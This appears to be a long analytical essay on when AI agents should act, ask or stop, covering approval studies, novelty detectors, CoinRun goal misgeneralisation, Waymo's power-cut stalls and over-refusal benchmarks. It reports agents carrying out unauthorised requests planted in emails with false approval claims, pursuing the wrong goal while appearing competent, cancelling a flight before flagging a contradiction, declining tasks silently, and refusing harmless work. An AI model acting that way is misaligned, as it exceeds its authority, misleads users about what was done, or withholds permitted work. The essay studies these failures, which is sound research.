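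One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that an automated reviewer passed to them, including all seven unrequested ones. Members of the third group first chose a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, which were spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Automated reviewer | Wrote own rules |
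|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment, their rate of blocking unrequested actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action individually. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group. Yan concludes that "ask is not a neutral compromise" between allowing and forbidding.

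Some of those approvals may have been sensible. All 31 participants in this group who were asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and a user who agrees to a helpful extra step has authorised it. But participants also approved 24 of 56 actions that, before the task, they had said the assistant should never take. That suggests they gave in when asked. However, nothing real was at stake, and people can reasonably change their minds when they see the details.

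Yan can't explain why the rule-writers approved more. They saw prompts only for the categories they had set to "ask", so the groups' approval rates cover different mixes of people and actions. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment ended, but the result was similar without them.

The group asked to approve every action stopped far more than Anthropic's testers did. Its members saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third of the prompts described something the user hadn't requested. Anthropic's testers had to notice a single dangerous command among many routine ones. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but people may read questions more carefully when refusal is often the right answer.

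### Fewer and better questions

Defenders of asking can reply that these results count against asking about everything. The manager with 200 agents had 2,000 questions a day to answer. If all of them concerned harmless actions, a check with Anthropic's false-alarm rate would block about eight, few enough for the manager to read properly. But the check would also let some harmful actions through without a question, and the manager would have no chance to catch those.

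Asking less often probably won't be enough, since even fresh testers missed most of the dangerous commands. Agents may also need to ask about things people can judge. Plans seem more promising than individual commands, since users rejected 39% of plans. But a user may reject a plan because it is inefficient or badly designed, so the figure doesn't show that people would notice a dangerous step. A plan written before the agent has looked at the drive also can't mention the .lgx files, so the agent would have to go back to the manager with a revised plan when it finds them.

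One question could then settle many cases. Instead of requesting approval for forty deletions, the agent could ask what to do with files it can't identify. The mentor in Plaut and colleagues' theorems answers this kind of question by choosing an action instead of approving the agent's proposal, and so does the user who has to pick one of two Bitcoin addresses. Such a question is harder to answer by reflex than a request to click "approve", although none of these studies tested whether people answer it more carefully.

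The agent could also ask only before irreversible steps. For reversible actions, Yan suggests giving the user a short countdown to cancel, or a way to undo the action afterwards. With good backups, the agent could delete the .lgx files without asking if the chance of harm was below the 20% threshold worked out earlier. Without backups, it could move the files to a holding folder, tell the manager, and delete them only after getting an answer. But even moving the files could cause harm that is hard to undo if the payroll program needs one of them before the manager reads the message.

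## Whether an agent can recognise an unprecedented situation

An agent can ask about the .lgx files only if it notices that its instructions don't cover them. Almost every position requires the agent to notice that a situation is new. A pessimistic learner has to identify the actions that its record barely covers, and an agent that relies on judgement has to see that a familiar concept no longer fits. Pure default-allow is the exception, because the agent proceeds whether or not the situation is new. An allowlist is nearly an exception too, although something still has to decide which actions match the list.

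### How novelty detectors work

A typical detector gives each situation a score and labels it novel if the score is above a threshold. It can miss a novel situation by labelling it familiar, or raise a false alarm by labelling a familiar one novel. Suppose temporary files score between 5 and 30 and the .lgx files score 25. With a threshold of 20, the detector flags the .lgx files along with some temporary ones. With a threshold of 30, it raises no false alarms but misses the .lgx files. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so only a better score can reduce both.

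Most of the research uses neural networks that sort pictures into categories. The simplest score is the network's confidence, which is the highest probability it gives to any category. Low confidence counts as a sign of novelty. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this score in 2016 as a baseline for later methods.

Other detectors use the network's features, the numbers it computes from a picture before choosing a category. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far those features are from the average for the nearest category, relative to how much each feature normally varies. A gap of 10 in a feature that normally varies by 2 counts as much as a gap of 50 in one that normally varies by 10.

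A density model instead learns how probable each picture is, given the training data, and treats improbable pictures as novel. Researchers can also train several networks on the same data and measure how much they disagree, as MOReL does. They hope the networks will agree on familiar inputs and disagree on new ones.

### Easy and hard cases

To test a detector, researchers leave some categories out of the training data or use pictures from another collection, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains. One common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random novel picture gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

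Another measure, FPR95, is the share of novel pictures that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. *AOE* (2026) and similar papers call this a false positive rate because they treat "familiar" as the positive answer. In the terms used here, it is the miss rate when the false-alarm rate is 5%.

The table combines results from two 2026 papers. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* tests one detector built on a model of pictures and text. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* tests 21 detectors on a strong network and gives the best result for each collection. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 categories, and ImageNet-1k has larger ones in 1,000.

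| Detector | Familiar pictures | Novel pictures | AUROC | Missed at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | 99.97% | 0.01% |
| Single | ImageNet-1k | Textures, such as stripes | 96.74% | 18.17% |
| Single | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (ten other categories) | 84.19% | 60.10% |
| Single | ImageNet-1k | NINCO (objects outside the 1,000 categories) | 84.16% | 60.90% |
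| Best of 21 | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-OOD (other unlisted categories) | 96.2% | 18.8% |
| Best of 21 | ImageNet-1k | Fi-ImageNet-1k (655 pictures from ImageNet-1k's own validation set) | 84.2% | 65.0% |

Detectors rarely mistake a handwritten digit for a photograph of an animal, but they often miss a new kind of object in an ordinary photograph. Stronger networks help. On NINCO, the best of the 21 detectors missed only 16.9%, compared with 60.9% for the single detector. But *Fi-ImageNet-1k* picks the best detector separately for each collection, while a company has to choose one before it knows what new things the detector will encounter.

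Suppose a detector for office files had error rates as bad as those in the last row, and the drive held 10,000 files, of which 40 were the .lgx files and the rest were familiar. The detector would flag 14 of the .lgx files and miss 26. It would also flag about 498 familiar files, so fewer than 3% of the files it flagged would be .lgx files.

More elaborate methods aren't reliably better. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares detectors on two hard sets of small images. The 2016 confidence score has an average AUROC of 80.27%, within a point of several newer methods. The Mahalanobis distance has 58.69%, and a version that combines several distances has 46.31%, worse than guessing. But a newer distance score has the lowest miss rate on the Fi-ImageNet-1k images, so the ranking depends on both the network and the kind of novel input.

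### What the scores leave out

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores of these kinds won't solve the problem. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that separate the two. It can label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence if the aeroplane has some of the features it associates with dogs. Confidence measures how clearly an input belongs to one familiar category rather than another, not whether it belongs to any of them.

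In one experiment, a network trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Training had not required it to learn features that separate cats from dogs, so the features of the two overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance, used to detect the dogs as novel, had an AUROC of only 53.7%, where 50% is chance. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet-1k, confidence scores missed more than 60% of novel pictures on average when 5% of familiar pictures were wrongly flagged as novel.

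An agent can also mistake a familiar situation for a new one. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a cup, each of which is a separate category. The network then has low confidence in any single label, although such photographs are common in its training data. When Li and colleagues used confidence to separate familiar pictures with several possible labels from novel ones, the AUROC was only about 60%.

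Tests on text give similar results. Li and colleagues tested a language model that had learned to judge, with 96.3% accuracy, whether one sentence follows from another. Confidence scores failed to flag as unfamiliar at least 95% of examples from one new collection and 92% from another. The first collection poses the same kind of problem in sentences from a different source, so failing to flag those examples may do no harm. For example, an office agent that knows how to archive reports shouldn't stop because a report was written in another department.

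Density models have a different flaw, in that they ignore how novel cases are distributed. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar numbers clustered around 0 and novel ones around 2, both with a spread of 1. A perfect density model of the familiar numbers treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although −2 is far more likely to be familiar. It ranks a novel number as more suspicious than a familiar one about 86% of the time, while a rule that treats larger numbers as more suspicious does so about 92% of the time. If the novel numbers had clustered around −2, it would have been better to treat lower numbers as more suspicious. The best detector therefore depends on what the novel cases are like, and by definition nobody has seen them.

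Disagreement among networks becomes a less reliable sign of an unfamiliar input as data accumulates. With enough familiar examples, the networks make similar predictions even about inputs unlike anything in the data. Networks trained on many pictures of cats and dogs, for instance, can come to agree on how to label an aeroplane, although those pictures only show how to separate cats from dogs.

One remedy is to train the network with an extra category for "anything else", but this can miss novel things that resemble familiar ones. Li and colleagues used keyboards and porcupines as the familiar categories, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network then classified bottles and cans as novel, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. They also trained a network to give low-confidence answers for unfamiliar pictures in general. That improved detection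 on most tests but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar pictures, which a useful network should handle.

Larger networks trained on more varied data detect more novel pictures. To estimate how far this could go, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on both the familiar and the novel pictures, though a real detector would not have the novel ones to train on. Even with features from the largest network they tested, the classifier's AUROC on a hard collection was more than five points below perfect. A more flexible classifier might close some of that gap. Existing detectors scored much lower than this classifier, so they have room to improve, but improving them may require knowledge of the novel pictures.

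### New under one description, old under another

The .lgx files are new if the agent classifies files by type, but ordinary old files if it classifies them by when somebody last opened them. Twenty yes-or-no features give more than a million possible descriptions, so a drive with 10,000 files can contain examples of fewer than 1% of them. With only one feature, such as whether something is a file, nothing on the drive is new. What a detector counts as new therefore depends on a prior choice of which differences matter.

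Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that experience alone can't settle that choice. Suppose an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range, and it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Among the rules that fit these examples, as many turn 0 into 9, or into any other number in the range, as turn 0 into 0. Most people would guess 0 because they bring to the data a preference for rules that leave numbers unchanged.

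They apply the point to AI safety with an invented word. Let E be any condition that holds throughout an agent's training but stops holding later, such as "the year is before 2027". Define "saferous" as safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe example in training is also saferous, so the training data fit both concepts equally well. A detector could protect against this by flagging when E stops holding. But some condition of this kind expires at every moment, so a detector that flagged them all would raise alarms constantly.

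The natural answer is to flag only changes that have a simple description, as Golden Handcuffs does with stopping complexity. Ebtekar and colleagues add that simplicity depends on the language of the description. Three words identify the text of *Hamlet* to someone who owns a copy, but anyone else needs the whole play. They therefore measure simplicity relative to the information a learner already has. By that standard, ".lgx" means little to an agent unless it has access to the company's software records.

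Designers can act on this even though they can't build the ideal predictor. Ebtekar and colleagues discuss classifiers that identify water birds by the water in the background. If the best possible predictor would make the same mistake with the same information, a better algorithm won't help, and designers have to supply the missing information. For the .lgx files, they could give the agent a list of the programs the office has used and the file types those programs produce.

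### What the theorems rule out

Learning to detect novelty from familiar examples also has formal limits. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) identify a condition that any learnable detection problem must meet, then prove that in several settings where it fails, no algorithm can learn to detect novelty. The difficulty is easiest to see when familiar and novel sources can produce the same input, because no label for that input is right every time.

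Fang and colleagues point out that some of the conditions behind these results may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that the results also depend on a demanding definition of learning, which requires one fixed number of examples to be enough for every version of the problem. If the number can vary with the version, several of the impossible cases become learnable, and the paper provides algorithms for them. But an office can't easily tell which version it faces, so it may not know when its agent has seen enough files.

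A simpler argument applies to any agent, however it learned. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) consider two states of the world that give an agent exactly the same information. An action is appropriate in one and inappropriate in the other. Since the agent's choice can depend only on its information, it must take the action with the same probability, a, in both. It follows that

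chance of acting wrongly in the bad state + chance of wrongly holding back in the good state = a + (1 − a) = 1.

At least one of these errors therefore has a probability of 50% or more. Acting at random doesn't help, because it only changes how the total probability is divided between the errors.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian consider attackers. For example, someone may email the agent asking it to pay a travel refund and stating that the department head has approved it. If the agent can't check the approval, it has to treat a true statement and a false one alike. The same arithmetic applies without an attacker. In the earlier example, the payroll program happened to read an exact duplicate. If the agent sees only the drive, that duplicate looks the same as a harmless one, so any detector that flags the dangerous deletion flags the harmless one just as often.

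The theorem applies only where such pairs exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't prove that they exist in every deployment. A record of which programs read which files would distinguish the two duplicates, and a call to the department head would settle whether to issue the refund. They predict that such ambiguity will become more common as agents become more autonomous. An agent that can't resolve the ambiguity can still choose which error to risk. If a wrong deletion does 99 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, it should rarely delete. Even perfect detection of new situations wouldn't remove the ambiguity, since an agent may correctly recognise that the .lgx files are new and still not know whether anyone needs them.

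### The agent that ran past the coin

The video game CoinRun, in which the agent described earlier ran past the coin to the end of the level, has become a standard test of whether agents notice that something important has changed. Langosco and colleagues call the agent's error goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This is harder to notice than a loss of skills because the agent still looks competent.

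Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, gave such an agent a mentor, a second agent trained on levels where the coin could be anywhere. They tested each method of deciding when to ask for help on 1,000 levels. Five of the methods made the agent ask when it was unsure which action to take. The agent did better with each of the five than it did without help, but it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level, which was the situation that was new to it.

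Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar screens into a small sphere and scores a new screen by its distance from the centre. Deep SVDD did somewhat better, particularly when it used the agent's internal features instead of the raw picture. But asking the mentor at random, with the same chance at every step, clearly beat the methods based on uncertainty and roughly matched Deep SVDD. Random questions came early enough for the mentor to guide the agent to the coin.

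To test whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems on the changed levels themselves. Both did far better than any of the detectors. The system given the raw screen asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The system given only the agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. It seems the agent's features didn't represent the coin. Heading right had always been enough in training, so the agent didn't need to learn to recognise a coin. A detector that relies on those features can't detect that the coin has moved.

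Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues in which the mentor takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asks when the probability of its most likely action falls below a threshold. In the other, it asks with a small fixed chance at every step, so in effect it asks after too long without success. With a 1% chance per step, it has about a 40% chance of having asked within 50 steps and 87% within 200. Disagreement among networks and Deep SVDD did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask.

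The time rule works only because going to the wrong place does no damage in CoinRun, as Plaut acknowledges. An office agent that asked after ten minutes without success might already have deleted the .lgx files. Or it might never ask, because it would be succeeding by its own measure.

CoinRun could be an unusually hard test, since the only change is the position of a small yellow object. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) therefore compared 23 methods across 19 environments, including other video games, navigation tasks and a simulated robot arm. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking for help at random did surprisingly well. Confidence scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments. When Danesh and colleagues let a learning algorithm practise in the test environments, it found much better times to ask in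 ten of the 19, so the existing methods had missed a lot of usable information. However, that result depends on practice with the novelties that the agent is supposed to find unfamiliar.

Better training can sometimes make detection unnecessary. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it appeared, but the designers had to know that the coin's position mattered. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that went for the coin after it kept learning on the changed levels without being told its rewards. The agent used concept extrapolation, which Armstrong proposed for concepts that coincide in training but differ in new situations. An agent that learns this way still needs some experience of the new situation before it acts irreversibly.

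### Detecting novelty while an agent works

An agent can also compare what happens with what it expected. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) use agents that learn to predict the next state of their environment. They object to thresholds that a designer sets by hand, because choosing one takes some idea of how large the novelties will be. Their detector instead treats a situation as familiar as long as

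D(both, history) ≤ D(both, nothing) − D(both, image).

"Both" is the model's estimate of the current state from its history and the latest image together. D is the distance between that estimate and one based on the history alone, on no information, or on the image alone. The detector raises an alarm when the first distance is greater than the second minus the third. If the distances are normally 1, 10 and 3, the situation counts as familiar because 1 is less than 10 − 3 = 7. If lava appears on the floor and the distances become 8, 9 and 4, the detector raises an alarm because 8 is greater than 9 − 4 = 5.

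Zollicoffer and colleagues tested this method on changes such as lava in a grid world and invisible cars in an Atari game, and report that it outperformed earlier detectors. It suits an agent that can see a change before it has to act. But some changes show up only in the results of the agent's own actions, sometimes only after several of them. If the agent deletes a file and the payroll program stops as a result, a surprising error message comes too late to prevent the stoppage.

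Agents built on language models can describe a situation in words, but they also miss novelties that depend on context. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one version, the sender claimed that the user or the company had already authorised the assistant to act. In the other, the sender said that a reply from the assistant would be fine. Two filters designed to catch malicious instructions had AUROCs of 43% and 59% at telling the versions apart. The filters saw only the email, which doesn't show whether the claim is true, so these results are better evidence that the filters lacked information than that no detector could succeed.

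In another of their experiments, three models received the right kind of information. A user authorised an agent to do one type of task, and someone later requested something outside that authority. In some runs, the agent handled up to ten legitimate requests before this one.

| Model | Carried out the unauthorised request, no history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
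| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The agents still carried out more than 90% of the authorised requests, so they hadn't simply become more reluctant to act. A record of ordinary cases seems to have helped them recognise an exceptional one. Even so, two of the three models went ahead about a quarter of the time. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who shapes the early requests could teach an agent the wrong precedents.

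### What depends on better detection

If detectors stay this poor, an allowlist will be affected least, because it checks whether an action is permitted and doesn't estimate how familiar the situation is. A default that forbids unfamiliar states will be affected more, because the agent proceeds whenever the detector misses an unfamiliar state, and false alarms block ordinary work. The harm from a false alarm depends on the consequences of refusing. MOReL's halt state gives no protection where its networks all make the same wrong prediction. The proofs about agents that respect precedent are unaffected, but approximations that rely on a handful of networks have the same weakness as MOReL.

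Relying on judgement has the same weakness, because an agent won't use its judgement on a gap it overlooks. An agent that asks only when it notices something odd may ask too late, when it has already passed the coin and reached the wall. Both approaches could rely partly on triggers that don't require recognising novelty, such as a pause before any deletion that nobody can undo. The agent would then pause before deleting the .lgx files even if it had misclassified them. It would also pause before deleting the payroll duplicate, though the manager would see nothing unusual and might well approve.

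Two experiments on working agents would do much to show how far to trust detection. In the first, researchers would train a detector on examples of the novel situations it has to recognise, as Trinh and colleagues did in CoinRun. If even that detector failed, the agent's observations would probably lack the necessary information, and the agent would need better records or have to ask its manager. If it succeeded, the second experiment would test detectors that had never encountered those situations. People who hadn't built the detectors would choose the test cases, fix the false-alarm rate in advance, and count only alarms raised before an irreversible step.

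For the same number of questions, the detectors would have to catch more harmful novel situations than two simpler methods, asking at random and pausing before every irreversible action. If one did so across many kinds of office and coding work, missing only a few per cent of these situations, a default triggered by unfamiliarity would become practical. If the simpler methods still caught more, developers would do better to base their defaults on missing permissions and irreversible actions, which an agent can check without knowing whether it has seen anything similar.

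## What default-deny costs and whether stopping is safe

Most steps in ordinary work are familiar, so even a detector much better than those tested on CoinRun would often stop an agent unnecessarily. The harm from these stops depends on how often they happen and what happens while the agent waits.

### How often an agent would stop

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps, of which 1 in 1,000 is unprecedented, and a gate halts it whenever a novelty detector raises an alarm. The detector catches 95% of the unprecedented steps and raises a false alarm on 5% of the familiar ones. This is generous, since many of the picture detectors described earlier missed more than half of the hard cases at that false-alarm rate. The gate then halts the agent

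- correctly, 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 times
- wrongly, 9,990 × 0.05 = 499.5 times.

Fewer than 2% of the stops are caused by anything new. A task of 200 steps halts about ten times, and if the alarms are independent, about one such task in 34,000 finishes without a stop.

The table shows how the result changes with fewer false alarms or a less familiar environment. The detector still catches 95% of unprecedented steps.

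| Unprecedented steps | False-alarm rate | Correct stops per 10,000 steps | False stops per 10,000 steps | Share of stops that are correct | Stops in a 200-step task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 9.5 | 499.5 | 1.9% | 10.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.5 | 40 | 19% | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 5% | 950 | 450 | 68% | 28 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 950 | 9 | 99% | 19 |

In a familiar environment, a better detector prevents most stops. When one step in ten is new, the better detector makes nearly every stop correct, but a 200-step task still halts 19 times. To reduce that number, someone has to write rules for the new situations or let the agent act in some of them.

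An agent may still be right to stop when an alarm goes off, even if few of its stops are correct. Suppose half of the unprecedented steps would do harm and none of the familiar ones would. With the detector in the first row, a flagged step has a 0.93% chance of doing harm. That is just below the 1% threshold worked out for the .lgx files, where the harm was 99 times the benefit, so carrying on would be slightly better. If the harm were 999 times the benefit, the threshold would be 0.1% and the agent should stop.

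### The harm that stopping does

Those thresholds assume that an agent that stops loses only the benefit of the action. Stopping can also do harm of its own, whether or not the action would have been safe. If that harm is S, refusing is better than going ahead only when

p > (B + S) / (B + H).

With B = 1 and H = 99, an S of 9 raises the threshold from 1% to 10%, and an S of 49 raises it to 50%. Once S reaches 99, stopping is never the better choice. S is usually close to zero for old files on a shared drive, but it can be large for a car at a busy junction.

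### Waymo's cars at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) told the state's public utilities regulator that 829 of its driverless taxis were in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 pm. The cars already had a rule to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes a car also requested confirmation from a remote worker and waited for a reply before proceeding.

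The arrangement caused few problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers slowed, leaving some cars standing at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. It counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and more than 96% of them ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo's figure counts stops, which averaged about two per car, whereas SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

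A moderate rise in demand can produce long waits. Suppose ten remote workers help driverless cars, and each answers one request a minute, or 600 an hour in total. At 500 requests an hour, cars rarely wait long. At 900 an hour, 300 requests are unanswered after the first hour, and a car that asks then has to wait half an hour. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars across the country in March 2026. A ratio like that depends on cars needing help at different times, but a power cut puts many of them in the same unusual situation at once. The average rate of novelty is therefore a poor guide to how many people an agent's operator needs on a bad day.

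The city's transport agency, writing also for the police, fire and emergency departments, described the effects in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The agency counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others obstructed fire crews at two fires, and seven incidents involved blocked public transport vehicles. Emergency dispatchers rang Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, because the cars still had to get off the streets.

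SFMTA acknowledges that it is hard to separate these effects from those of the power cut, and believes that many incidents went unrecorded because its staff were too busy. The queue for confirmations can't explain every obstruction, because firefighters found a Waymo in their way at the substation at about 2:20 pm, well before the surge in requests. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were also blocking one another. Freeing them could be difficult if the remote workers deal with each car separately.

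Self-driving cars generally stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure, according to Philip Koopman, an expert on their safety (Fortune, 2025). He thought the cars' software had not failed and called the event an "operational management failure".

Waymo's main changes reduced the number of requests its cars send to remote workers. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and staff can mark a whole region as having a power cut. Waymo's product director told city officials that cars with this information don't need to contact a remote worker at a dark light, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. One decision about the power cut can therefore replace many decisions about single junctions. Waymo also said it had improved staffing for major incidents, but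 it wouldn't tell officials how many people it had added.

### Robots that freeze in a crowd

Waymo's cars stopped because they were waiting for an answer, but a robot can also stop because its planner finds no acceptable path. Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. A typical planner predicts where each pedestrian will be over the next few seconds, rules out those areas, and looks for a path through what is left. If its estimate of a person's speed could be off by half a metre per second in either direction, that person's possible positions span three metres after three seconds. In a dense crowd, these areas overlap until no path remains, and the robot stops or makes needless detours, although a person could usually get through.

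Trautman and Krause argue that more accurate prediction would do little to solve the problem. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) gives the example of people walking shoulder to shoulder towards a robot. Even if the robot knew exactly where each person would go in its absence, it would find no gap. A human pedestrian would keep walking, because the others would make room. A planner that predicts each person separately leaves out this cooperation.

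Trautman tested the idea in 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at busy times. The more cautious planner, which ignored cooperation, behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that modelled it. In one run, a robot hit the wall while trying to get out of people's way.

A recent study supports the point about prediction. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) simulated a robot crossing a three-metre-wide square among 11 to 21 pedestrians. A classical planner that knew everyone's true position and speed reached its goal without a collision in 95.2% of runs in the thinnest crowd and 74.8% in the densest, and it froze more as the crowd grew. The researchers' own policy, trained with 11 to 16 pedestrians, had a success rate that fell from 96.2% to 86.4%, and it spent less than 1% of its time frozen. Two older learned policies succeeded in only 12.0%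 and 9.8% of runs in the densest crowd, so replacing a cautious planner with a learned one can make performance much worse.

A rule that kept the robot out of crowds denser than those in its training would have barred it from the densest crowd. That would have prevented the collisions that occurred in about one run in eight, but also all of the new policy's successes there. The simulated pedestrians follow fixed rules, and real people may be less predictable.

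An office agent could freeze for a similar reason if it assumed nobody would react to its actions. If the staff notice a missing file within the hour and can restore it in minutes, many steps that look unsafe to the agent are acceptable.

### Choosing a fallback

Engineers choose different fallback actions for different machines. Some electric locks release when the power fails, so that people can escape from a fire, while others stay locked, so that a thief can't get into a storeroom by cutting the power. Manufacturers call the first kind "fail-safe" and the second "fail-secure". Saltzer and Schroeder's "fail-safe defaults" deny access, so they correspond to fail-secure locks. The right choice depends on whether a wrongly locked door or a wrongly unlocked one would do more harm. Many doors don't require this choice, because they stay locked from the outside but can always be opened with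 the inside handle.

An agent's fallback can be divided in the same way. If the office agent meets something unfamiliar, it could keep the power to read files and write to the manager but lose the power to delete anything or send anything else.

SAE International's standard J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, describes a minimal-risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A highly automated car has to reach this state without relying on a person to take over when it leaves its approved conditions, which might include certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather. Depending on the car and the situation, it may stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or drive to a depot.

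These options carry very different risks for other people. A car stopped at a junction may be unlikely to crash, but it can still hold up an ambulance. Dozens of stopped cars are a bigger problem than one, so a fallback that works for a single vehicle may not work for a fleet. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that during the power cut, the company eventually directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

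For software agents, the safest time to stop is often before a job begins. Suppose the office agent is moving the payroll folder to a new disk, deleting each original as it goes, and a gate halts it halfway. Neither disk then has a complete folder, and the payroll program may fail. If the agent copies everything first, checks the copy and deletes the originals last, it can stop at any point before the deletions and still leave a working folder.

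Agents don't reliably plan this way. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a travel task with contradictory rebooking instructions. Seven models cancelled the traveller's existing flight before they pointed out the contradiction, so stopping at that point would leave the traveller without a flight.

An agent also has to tell someone that it has stopped. In 17.8% of the runs where agents should have held back, they avoided the harmful action but never made clear that they were declining the task, so a user could easily think it was done.

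Doing nothing isn't always the best fallback, even when it does no immediate harm. A reader of *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* suggested that an agent with no acceptable plan could keep its options open while it gathers information and consults others, but warned that an agent nobody yet trusts might do more damage that way than by doing nothing. A compromise would be to let the office agent look up which program uses .lgx files but not move them.

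### Needless refusals by language models

A language model can refuse a task even when no gate stops it. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) defines over-refusal as refusing a harmless task, even one that contains sensitive material. For example, a model might refuse to translate a threatening letter for the person who received it.

An agent can become more careful without becoming less useful. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) tested seven openly available models. After 20 ordinary tasks in the same session, the share of harmful requests that the models handled safely was 9 to 52 percentage points higher than at the start, and they did no worse on separate tests of tool use.

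Liu and colleagues measured both kinds of error together. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks and tested 17 models on them. The agent should complete one task in each pair, but should refuse or ask in the other because of a single change, such as a missing detail or a broken tool. An agent that always refuses or always acts gets no pairs right.

| Model | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should hold back |
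|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% |

The average agent failed on 19.4% of the tasks it should have completed, but some of those failures were botched attempts, so the rate of needless refusal must be lower. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting. The best model got both versions right in only 59.5% of pairs.

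The agents were also no better at holding back on the tasks where caution mattered most. They correctly held back on 58.5% of tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email, and on 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. An agent that refuses in the wrong places can lose a lot of useful work and still prevent few accidents.

The wording of the prompt also matters. In Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's study, telling GPT-4o to check first made it stall on nearly every permitted task. In Bonagiri and colleagues' 2025 study, telling agents to quit in specified situations barely reduced helpfulness, though that result applies only to ambiguous tasks.

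### When denial costs too much

Default-deny can make an agent useless if new situations are frequent, the detector is noisy, the agent has no safe way to stop, or help is slow. These effects multiply. A 200-step task that halts ten times and waits 30 minutes for each answer spends five hours waiting. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step and answers in two minutes, the same task would wait less than a minute in total on average. But faster answers help little if the person answering has stopped reading the questions.

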